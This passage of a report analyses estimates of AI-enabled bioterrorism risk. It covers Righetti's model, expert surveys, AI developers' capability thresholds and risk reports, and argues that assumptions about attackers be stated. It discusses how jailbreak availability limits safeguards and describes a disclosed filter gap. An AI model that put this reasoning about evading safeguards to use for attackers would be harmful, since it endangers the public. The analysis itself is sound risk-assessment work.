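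This comparison was one of several that informed the intent rate, so correcting it doesn't settle what the rate should be. But the appendix also gives a much lower overall estimate, that one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with an interval from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The model's rate for graduates, 1 in 33 million, is above that interval, and neither passage gives a reason for the difference.

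| Intent rate for graduates and others | Without AI | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| One-third of the model's rates | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| 1 in a billion, as in the appendix | 0.12% | 0.3% |

All three rows double the rate in the AI case and leave the PhDs' rate unchanged. The risk without AI barely changes, because most of it comes from PhDs, but the increase due to AI shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to less than 0.2. The estimate of what AI adds therefore depends on the intentions of people who are almost harmless today, and there is very little evidence about them.

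### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make the results too low and others make them too high.

| Left out | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Larger groups and states | Both cases too low |
| Weapons that do not cause epidemics | Both cases too low |
| Accidental releases, and theft of existing viruses | Both cases too low |
| Any effect of AI on perseverance or cost | AI case too low |
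| Developers' safeguards | AI case too high |
| Better public defences in future | Both cases too high |
| Other technology that makes laboratory work easier | Future risk without AI too low, so AI's share too high |

Groups and states are probably the largest omission, because a well-funded team could build something deadlier even if it gained less from AI.

The importance of weapons that don't spread depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Righetti calculates that attacks with these weapons would reach 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were more than ten annually, each killing over 100 people. Leaving them out therefore changes expected deaths very little, except possibly for a large bacterial weapon that only a well-resourced group could make. But under a definition like that of California's SB 53, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, these attacks could make up much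 of the risk.

The estimate is a lower bound on total biological risk, as Righetti suggests, only if his inputs are right and the AI has no safeguards. If safeguards prevented two-thirds of the increase, the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI case would fall from 1.4% to about 0.6%.

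## How far independent estimates differ and why

Others have also estimated how likely humans are to cause a deadly epidemic. The eleven reviewers of Righetti's report gave their own figures for his scenario. Williams and colleagues also asked their 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the overall risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters before and after they learned the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

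Two estimates predate capable AI. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Richard Lugar polled 85 security experts. Their median estimate for the chance of a major biological attack was 10% over five years, or about 2% a year. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculated the chance of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens.

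| Estimate | Event | Minimum deaths | Median chance per year | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 10,000 | 0.15% | about 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Any human-caused epidemic in 2028 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Any human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 100,000, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% |
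| Lugar | Major biological terrorist attack | "Numerous" | about 2% | |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens | Not specified | 0.016% to 0.8% (a range) | |

The different death thresholds hardly affect the comparison with Righetti, because his range for deaths puts about 95% of epidemics above 100,000. The causes counted matter more, since the surveys by Williams and Parry include accidents and attacks by groups and states, while Righetti counts only lone attackers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that rated deliberate misuse of such research about as serious a risk as accidents. If the same were true of all human-caused epidemics, deliberate attacks would account for half of the surveys' 0.3%, or 0.15%. That equals Righetti's estimate but includes attacks by groups and states, so it implies a lower risk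 from lone attackers than he estimates.

The surveys' 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever AI the respondents expected by then, so it is also not a baseline without AI. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 1.5% if AI reaches some level of ability, and sees a 10% chance that it will. Her overall 0.3% then implies a risk of 0.17% if AI falls short. Reaching that level therefore multiplies the risk by nine, rather than the five suggested by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%.

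### The review of Righetti's estimate

Righetti looked for six experts with differing published views. They included Rocco Casagrande, the owner of Gryphon Scientific, and Kathleen Vogel, a professor who wrote a book on whether fears of biological weapons are exaggerated. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the surveys by Williams and Parry, recommended the five superforecasters.

The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave a low and a high value for every input in his model. After seeing the result, they could replace it with their own overall judgement. They then saw one another's answers and could revise theirs.

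| Median (90% interval) | Righetti | All reviewers | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, without AI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Chance in the AI case | about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths in the AI case | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
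| Difference in deaths | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Righetti describes the experts' medians as similar to his, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. But his estimate of how much AI adds, which is what a developer mainly needs to know, is six times theirs. The experts also thought AI would raise the number of people able to make a virus to 350,000, about a third of his 981,000.

In the experts' median estimates, the chance of an epidemic triples but expected deaths rise by only 40%, which is hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the middle expert on one question may not be the middle expert on another. Some experts may also have expected the additional attackers to be less deadly.

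Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In several cases, their ranges for the same input did not overlap. Four reviewers argued that people with technical training are less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite.

### What the agreement is worth

Righetti acknowledges that showing reviewers his estimates may have anchored them, pulling their answers towards his. If each reviewer moved halfway from a private estimate to Righetti's 0.15% on a logarithmic scale, their final median of 0.1% would imply a private median of 0.07%. If they moved four-fifths of the way, it would imply 0.02%. Righetti asked reviewers for a quick estimate before they read most of the evidence, and comparing those answers with the final ones would directly test for anchoring.

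Reviewers who use the same model can also share its mistakes. For example, if the draft overstated the rate of presidential assassination plots, all eleven reviewers may have relied on that figure.

The agreement is still some evidence in Righetti's favour. Eleven informed people spent hours on his argument and were free to reject its conclusion, and as a group they mostly ended up within a factor of two or three of it. This makes a gross error in his reasoning less likely, but it is weaker evidence than eleven separate estimates would be.

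The survey by Williams and colleagues is a better check on Righetti's estimate, because its respondents had not seen his figures and he says he did not know their median when he made the estimate. The survey and the estimate still overlap, because Righetti helped write the survey study, took some of his inputs from it, and recruited his superforecasters from its respondents.

### How forecasts respond to evidence about AI

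Williams and colleagues asked experts how the risk in 2028 would change under 13 scenarios for AI capability. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% in the one where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

The written test produced the higher figure, which is odd because it is much weaker evidence that novices could succeed. Perhaps respondents took a high score as a sign that AI would help experts too. The gap is small, but it suggests that respondents answered more from general alarm about capable AI than from a calculation for each scenario.

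The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts were judging measures that work as intended, so their estimate provides no evidence on how often the measures would fail.

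OpenAI's model o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, though most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers implied that the median expert's forecast should then rise to 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues, who began their survey after August 2025, still found a median of 0.3%. They surveyed a different group, and some respondents may not have known about o3. People may also consider a test less important once AI has passed it. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that the risk is now 1.5% because a model has passed.

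A quarter of Parry's forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These figures differ by a factor of 200, while the ends of Righetti's 90% interval differ by a factor of 70. One careful estimator's interval can therefore be narrower than the spread of estimates among informed people.

Few forecasters changed their estimates much after the laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates became much more alike, perhaps partly because they had seen one another's forecasts and moved towards the group.

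Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a new trial found that novices succeeded 25% of the time with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold improvement for novices roughly doubled the estimated risk. One would expect this increase if novices accounted for a third of the original risk and the risk from everyone else stayed the same. In Righetti's model, people without a biology doctorate account for a similar share of the risk before AI, about 30%, although his figure excludes accidents.

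### The record of earlier forecasts

Righetti cites a 50% chance of an attack from the Lugar survey, but respondents did not estimate that figure directly. They gave separate estimates for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks over the next five years, with medians of 10%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The chance of at least one attack would be 48% if these risks were independent, but only 25% if they overlapped as much as possible. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, but still wrote that the combined risk was "as high as 50%".

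Others distorted Lugar's results further. A review of how people had used his survey, by the research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2024), lists a news item from the Bellona Foundation. Judging by its web address, the item presented his combined ten-year figure of 70% as the chance of nuclear terrorism. The median estimate for a nuclear attack in that period was 20%.

No major biological attack with numerous deaths has occurred in the 21 years since the survey. This is only weak evidence against the median forecast, because a risk of 2% a year would leave a 64% chance of no such attack over that period. The average forecast, nearly 20% over five years, would still leave a 40% chance. The three respondents who gave more than 75% look badly wrong, though they also allowed some chance that no attack would happen.

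The Pentagon's scientific advisers considered this kind of problem in JASON's *Rare Events* (2009). According to Aftergood's *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (2009), they advised against trying to predict extreme terrorist attacks because there was too little data to validate the models, and "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". They thought it might be useful to assume that rare events are related to more frequent ones that researchers can model.

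The laboratory trial allowed a partial check of forecasts against results. Superforecasters predicted that 8% of novices would succeed without AI and 16% with it, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Expertise in virology evidently did not help people judge what novices could do.

The 15 forecasters who best predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, and predicting the trial doesn't test a forecaster's judgement about that.

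Forecasters have also erred in both directions. AI did well on virology questions years earlier than they predicted, but it helped beginners in the laboratory less than they expected. A simple correction, such as doubling every expert estimate, would therefore not make their forecasts reliable.

### How much the method matters

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction. Extinction is far worse than the epidemics in the other estimates, but these results show how much the choice of method can matter.

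| Method | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference (2% by 2100, spread evenly) | 1 in 4,600 |
| Risk of a pandemic from research × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Extrapolation from terrorist attacks | 1 in 700,000 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 1 in 2 million |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a pandemic leads to extinction at 1 in 10,000, but they call this number somewhat arbitrary and say that all of the results could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

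Their extrapolation from terrorism can also produce an estimate for smaller disasters. It assumes that attacks which kill ten times as many people are about a third as common:

**Share of attacks that kill at least N people = 1 ÷ √N**

Assuming one attack a year, the formula gives about a 0.3% annual chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, the same as the surveys' median. This match is probably a coincidence, because the formula describes attacks that kill someone, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for 1972 to 2014 killed anyone. Counting only that incident lowers the result to less than 0.01% a year.

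Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that such uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Suppose a model puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the model's figure. The calculation is correct, but almost all of the increase depends on the 1%, which is itself a guess. Someone who put the chance of such an error at 1 in 10,000 would raise the model's figure by only a tenth.

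### What sceptics and the concerned disagree about

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that judging the risk confidently requires both a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. It finds existing studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. Dario Amodei, by contrast, argues for concern in an essay quoted by Transformer. He fears that AI could enable malicious amateurs and warns that it could also let experts cause destruction on a larger scale.

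Part of this dispute is about intent. Amodei fears that many people might want to commit biological attacks, whereas Manheim and Batalis emphasise that people with the skill to carry them out rarely want to. Righetti's reviewers also disagreed about intent. One decided that it would be too speculative to assume a higher intent rate in the AI case, but nearly half of Righetti's estimated increase in risk depends on that assumption.

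Resources cause less disagreement. One reviewer thought the cost of materials and equipment would limit how much AI could add, while another pointed out that attackers might borrow money. Savings change Righetti's estimate only modestly, but access to equipment could matter more.

The dispute over uplift is partly about which kind of help matters. Sceptics such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasise practical skill, and the trial with 2025 models supports them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, tells Transformer that getting an answer assembled from many sources is very different from searching for each piece of information. He adds that researchers understand less about the operational side of an attack, which most tests of AI leave out. Hailey Wingo, of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, thinks help with carrying out an attack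 could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon.

Righetti's model includes no increase in risk from AI's help with operations. If such help raised operational success from 33% to 50% for everyone without a biology doctorate, the annual chance of an epidemic in his AI case would rise from 1.4% to almost 2%. The laboratory trial that sceptics cite didn't test operations, so it doesn't address this concern. But those who raise the concern have little evidence about how large the effect would be.

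Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, expects AI agents to run specialised biological design tools for their users within a few years. That would affect both uplift and harm, because the tools might help people make something more dangerous than a known virus. Montague's objection that a new organism would still need slow and expensive tests applies here.

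Estimates also differ on how much harm attackers could cause with known viruses. One reviewer expected biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, while Righetti assumes the same average death toll for every group. In his AI case, multiplying the central inputs gives an added risk of 30,000 deaths a year. If epidemics started by people without a biology doctorate killed only a hundredth as many people as he assumes, this would fall to about 3,300, and most of the added deaths would come from AI helping experts.

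## Stating the assumptions in a risk report

Righetti published his inputs, so other people can find his mistakes. Anyone who doubts his intent rate can replace it and see how much the result changes. Readers can't do this when a developer writes only that a risk is "low", because they can't tell which assumptions about attackers the rating depends on.

### What a usable statement contains

Readers can check an assumption if the developer states the actor it applies to, its value or range, the evidence for it, how an error would affect the conclusion, and what observation would show that the assumption is wrong. The table gives an example from the invented country, where AI adds 2,000 expected deaths per serious attempt. The developer there has promised to hold back any model that adds more than 1,000 expected deaths a year.

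| What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Lone science graduates with less than $100,000 who keep working for a year |
| Value | 0.1 serious attempts a year, with a range of 0.01 to 1 |
| Evidence | Published plots since 1970, with an allowance for plots that never came to light |
| Effect if wrong | AI adds 200 deaths a year at 0.1 attempts, and more than 1,000 if there are over 0.5 |
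| What would show it wrong | Three confirmed attempts within five years |

The chance of three or more attempts in five years would be about 1% if the true rate were 0.1 attempts a year, but 46% if it were 0.5. This test is slow and misses undetected attempts, but a developer who names it in advance will find it harder to explain the evidence away later.

A developer that works out how an error would affect its decision may also find that it doesn't need a precise estimate. The decision is the same whether there are 0.05 attempts a year or 0.2, so the developer only has to argue that there are fewer than 0.5. The range in the table goes up to 1, so the developer can't yet be confident of that on this evidence.

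### Who the attacker is in each threshold

Developers are most specific about attackers when they define capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes a consensus among them that a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards once it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

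The next table compares this with Anthropic's current thresholds and with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Significant help with a biological threat | Other available resources |
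| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help with weapons that could be catastrophic | Not specified |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing the scarce experts they need for novel weapons | Human experts |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
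| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole production cycle alone | Not specified |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The lower thresholds cover different people, although they look similar. Google defines its actor by resources and OpenAI by skill, so a virologist with $20,000 fits Google's description but not OpenAI's, which covers novices. Companies also use the same label for different actors. In May 2025, Microsoft's High level covered help with known weapons for people with a science education, and its Critical level covered help for low-skilled people.

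OpenAI does not specify how many novices a model must help to reach its High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Righetti estimates that 20 million science graduates could afford an attempt, so for that group High could mean enabling anywhere from 2,000 people to 20 million.

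Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so Google can't apply it without estimating the number of attempts. Suppose two companies have identical models and agree on what their tests measured, but one uses OpenAI's threshold and the other uses Google's. They could still reach opposite conclusions. The first has to decide whether the uplift is meaningful help. The second must also decide whether the added harm is severe, and the two estimators in the invented country put that harm at 2,000 and 20 deaths a year for the same uplift.

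Anthropic's May 2025 threshold for people with basic scientific training was more specific than the current wording of CB-1, which has no time limit or baseline. It assumed that these people had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise, and it compared their chances of success with their chances using the online resources of 2023. Because the threshold stated these assumptions, a critic could question them, for example by asking whether a year was long enough.

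CB-2 shows most clearly how a few words can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Its earlier wording covered significant help to actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already met this description if it was read literally. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold, because it thought the literal reading missed the danger it had in mind, and it said it would probably revise the wording. The newer wording is about replacing scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others.

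The difference matters for Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model. Anthropic judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That uplift would cross a threshold defined by significant help to such attackers, but not necessarily one defined by replacing their experts. For example, a model that lets a team's existing experts work twice as fast makes the team more dangerous without replacing any of them.

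### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains much more about attackers than the company's thresholds do. For known weapons, Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low but not negligible". The table lists the assumptions that most affect that rating.

| Assumption | What Anthropic published | How it is stated |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Individuals or small groups with modest resources | Explicit, without a budget |
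| Their skill | Uncertain | Explicit, without a range |
| Length of the project | Months | Explicit, rough figure |
| Help a non-expert needs | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | Explicit, rough figure |
| How often a good, publicly known way round the safeguards exists | At most 1 day in 5 to 10 | Quantified |
| Number of attackers | Possibly a "relatively small" rate of attempts | No value |
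| Share of attackers who persist | Nothing | Missing |
| AI's effect on the chance of success | Test scores that are hard to translate | No value |
| Deaths in an attack | Comparisons with past pandemics | No value for an attack |

Anthropic's assumption that non-experts need dozens of queries over a long period is the closest to being usable as stated. Anthropic names the actor, gives a rough number of queries, and acknowledges that some people might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. It still expects its safeguards to reduce the risk in that case, but it has less confidence in them.

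The effect of safeguards depends on how many sessions an attacker needs. Suppose that a reliable way around them is publicly known on one day in ten, at random. Someone who needs help on 60 different days will get it on about six of them, so the safeguards remove nine-tenths of the help. Someone who needs only one long session has a 96% chance of finding a suitable day within a month, so the safeguards merely delay the help. The situation in February was better than in this example, because Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known method since May 2025, and most of the methods its paid testers found seemed to make the model's answers worse.

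The evidence for the assumption is weaker. Anthropic reasons that making a biological weapon is complex and takes months, so a non-expert would need guidance throughout, but it cites no study of this. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, which is a small reason to doubt the assumption. Anthropic promises to consider any change in how long an attacker needs access, but doesn't specify what result would persuade it that this had changed. A trial comparing a single long session with several weeks of access would be an obvious test.

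Attackers' skill is a harder case, because Anthropic admits its uncertainty but does not explain what follows from it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One success is little evidence of how many others would fail, but a developer that treats inexperience as a barrier should say how many novices would have to succeed in a trial before it dropped that assumption.

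The most serious omission is the number of attackers. Anthropic monitors this number for change but gives no starting value, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has changed. When Anthropic later published cases of biological misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, readers could not tell whether these were more or fewer than it had assumed in February. The company cites Righetti's report when it writes that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but it uses none of his figures for attempts and gives none of its own.

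The verdict is just as hard to check. A 0.1% and a 0.001% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people might both count as "very low", but the first means 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 10. Mowshowitz doubts that the terms have a strict definition, and notes that Anthropic later changed the February rating to "low". Without numbers, readers can't know whether the change meant a risk twice as high or a hundred times as high.

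For novel weapons, Anthropic rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. It reasoned that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its release, and that each was plausible but all three were highly unlikely to happen together. If "plausible" means a 10% chance at each step, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If it means 30%, the chance is 2.7%, or 27 times as high.

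Anthropic was much more exact about what the model could do than about who might misuse it. In one trial, people with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures would rule out the dangerous ability, and the average was 5.6. It therefore specified a result that would have changed its conclusion about the model, but it specified none that would change its assumptions about attackers. It also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to a team developing a novel weapon.

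### How OpenAI and Google reached their verdicts

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and presented its biological tests as ruling out Critical. With this precaution, OpenAI doesn't have to decide how many novices a model would help. But it still has to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, which depends on how many people try to get past them and how long they persist.

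Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that the model had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models had still not reached the critical level (Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026)).

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
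| Verdict | May have reached CB-1, very low risk with safeguards | Treated as High | Below CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Actor | Modest resources, basic technical background | Basic technical background | Low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Today's public internet | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Time attackers need | Weeks or months | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold |
| Number of attackers | No value | Not part of the threshold | Needed for expected harm, but no value in the threshold |

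Google's framework treats any model that has not reached a threshold as an acceptable risk. The latest version adds a lower level for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches a threshold, Google may consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and accept weaker safeguards if such attempts are rare. Taking attackers into account at this point is sensible, but Google should state what rate of attempts it infers from such a short record and how uncertain that rate is.

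The verdicts also depend on the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and Anthropic had reasoned similarly about CB-1 when it strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. With Mythos 5 and CB-2, Anthropic had serious doubts but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. When the evidence is unclear, a developer that has to rule out an ability will act as if the model has it, while one that waits for proof will not. A risk report should state which rule the developer used, because the rule can decide the verdict even if everyone agrees on the test results.

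### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic later decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but thought this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

The reviewers' main criticism was that the decision relied on the subjective judgements of very few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the relevant evaluations, and only three gave feedback on help with chemical weapons. Even if nine experts all judged that a model could not replace a specialist, up to 28% of similar experts could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. The reviewers found no new automated tests for CB-2 introduced since May 2026, and they wanted Anthropic to develop some and recruit more experts.

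The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants could spend up to two or three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. At the prices they quote, the humans' time would cost $300 to $750 and the tokens $50, a ratio of 6 to 15, but this leaves out the graphics processor that the model could also use. They asked Anthropic to give the model a larger budget, show how its score changes with the budget, or justify the present limit.

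Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this highly concerning because the company's evidence in this area was largely subjective and its confidence had fallen.

These criticisms all concern how well Anthropic measured the model's ability. The reviewers did not ask how many well-resourced teams might want a novel weapon or how long they would work on it, although the danger of a mistaken CB-2 decision depends on both. Their agreement with Anthropic therefore lends some support to its view of the model, but does not support any particular estimate of the risk.

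### How much to publish

The strongest reason for secrecy is that details could help attackers. Anthropic reasonably removed information from its February report about who is exempt from its filters, an entire section on its safeguards, and one way an attacker might get help. But it published its assumptions about attackers' skill and the length of their projects. It could also have published a range for the number of attackers, because a developer's estimate of that number wouldn't help any of them.

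Some assumptions about attackers need more care when published. A detailed account of the step where most people fail could show attackers where to focus their effort, so a developer might publish only the overall chance of success. Publicity about a large uplift could also persuade more people to try. However, a developer that announces its model may have reached CB-1 has already created most of that publicity, and publishing a range for the number of attackers would add little.

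The other objection is that numbers create false precision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that limits on risk itself are more direct than limits on capability, but hard to apply reliably because future risks are difficult to estimate. A figure of 0.1 attempts a year could mislead readers who don't realise how little evidence there is for it. Giving a range of 0.01 to 1 is more honest, and shows that the estimate of harm could be ten times too high or too low. Writing "low" instead would be no more accurate and would hide the developer's uncertainty. Developers should also say whose judgement a range represents, since even Righetti's reviewers disagreed widely.

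A confidential review can cover information that a developer has good reason to withhold. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 proposed that an outside assessor see all the non-public data, question the company further, and then publish conclusions about the risk. Even a partial review can find mistakes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February report about automated AI research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

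Reviewers may need access to a company's systems as well as its documents. In February, Anthropic listed the users exempt from its filters: up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. The filter gap it disclosed in August had also given about 50,000 people unfiltered access through human feedback platforms, and many of the vendors who vetted them could not have screened out even CB-1 actors (The Next Web). An auditor might have found this gap by testing the filters on each stream of traffic, but could not have found it by reading the February report.

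Confidential review only works if it happens before a developer has settled the question. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that oversees Anthropic could request an external review of the company's August report but had not done so. Google aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google wrongly concluded that a model was below that level because it assumed too few attackers, this commitment would not require it to disclose that assumption.

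## Revising the assumptions when conditions change

An estimate of misuse depends on the conditions around a model as well as the model itself, so it can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The table shows which inputs each main kind of change alters.

| Change | Input it alters | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer releases a comparable model | Baseline for marginal risk | The rival model's results on the same biology tests |
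| An open-weight model catches up | Share of attackers who can get help without safeguards | Biology tests of each leading open-weight model |
| Laboratory automation lowers the skill needed | Chance of success, with and without AI | A repeat trial in which people with only the internet do better |
| More people become interested | Intent rate | Intelligence about plots, repeated searches of AI companies' records |
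| Safeguards weaken | Share of the uplift that reaches attackers | Audits, reports of new ways round the safeguards |

Changes outside AI can greatly increase the harm that AI adds. In the earlier example, perfect information raised expected deaths from 500 to 10,000 a year, with only 1% of informed attackers succeeding at the practical work. If automated equipment raised that share to 10%, the same AI would add 95,000 deaths a year instead of 9,500.

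Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that progress elsewhere in biotechnology may already have lowered some of the material barriers to an attack. Governments can raise those barriers again, for example by regulating orders of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave tempered praise to new US rules on such orders, according to an article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If the rules halved every attacker's chance of getting materials, they would halve both the baseline and the harm that AI adds. Estimators should therefore be as ready to revise their estimates down as up.

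In its February 2026 report, Anthropic promises to consider significant changes in three assumptions about attackers:

- **How long they need access to a model.** This affects how much help safeguards can block.
- **The number of potential actors.** This affects the number of attempts, although the phrase could mean people who are able to attack or people who want to.
- **The complexity of the pathway.** This affects the chance of success, most of all for weak actors.

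Anthropic doesn't define what would count as a significant change in any of these assumptions, but it is more specific about its safeguards. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's, to check that the filters block the same content on each. It also looks for signs that buyers would pay more for a way around its filters than the $45,000 it will pay a researcher for reporting one. A comparable rule for attackers would set a number of attempts, or a length of access, at which Anthropic would redo its estimate.

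### If the intent rate doubles

If the intent rate doubles in the invented country, the harm that AI adds depends on the reason.

| | Before | Doubled for reasons unrelated to AI | Doubled because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year without AI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Serious attempts a year with AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
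| **Added by AI** | **2,000** | **4,000** | **5,000** |

A doubling in the number of serious attempts may not change a developer's decision. The developer in the previous section estimates 0.1 serious attempts a year and has promised to hold back any model that adds more than 1,000 expected deaths. If attempts doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected deaths added by the model would rise from 200 to 400, still well below the limit.

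The developer would also be unlikely to notice. It promised to reconsider after three confirmed attempts within five years, but at 0.2 attempts a year the chance of seeing that many is only 8%. Serious attempts are so rare that counting them would reveal only a very large change, so developers need to track something that happens more often.

Anthropic could repeat its 30-day search of user activity, which found about 35 research efforts, as McPhillips reported for CNN. A series of such counts could show a trend. Because counts vary by chance, a second one would have to reach about 54 to be good evidence of an increase. Anthropic would also have to correct for growth in its user base and improvements in its detection methods. Even then, more research by state-linked scientists wouldn't necessarily mean that more people want to start an epidemic.

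Opinion surveys are less useful for this purpose. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This figure combines present and future risk, and the experts were mainly concerned that AI makes the work easier, not that more people want to do it.

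Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about attackers' plans and intentions. Even if a government can't share its intelligence, it could tell developers whether attempts seem to be getting more common, which would be enough to prompt a review.

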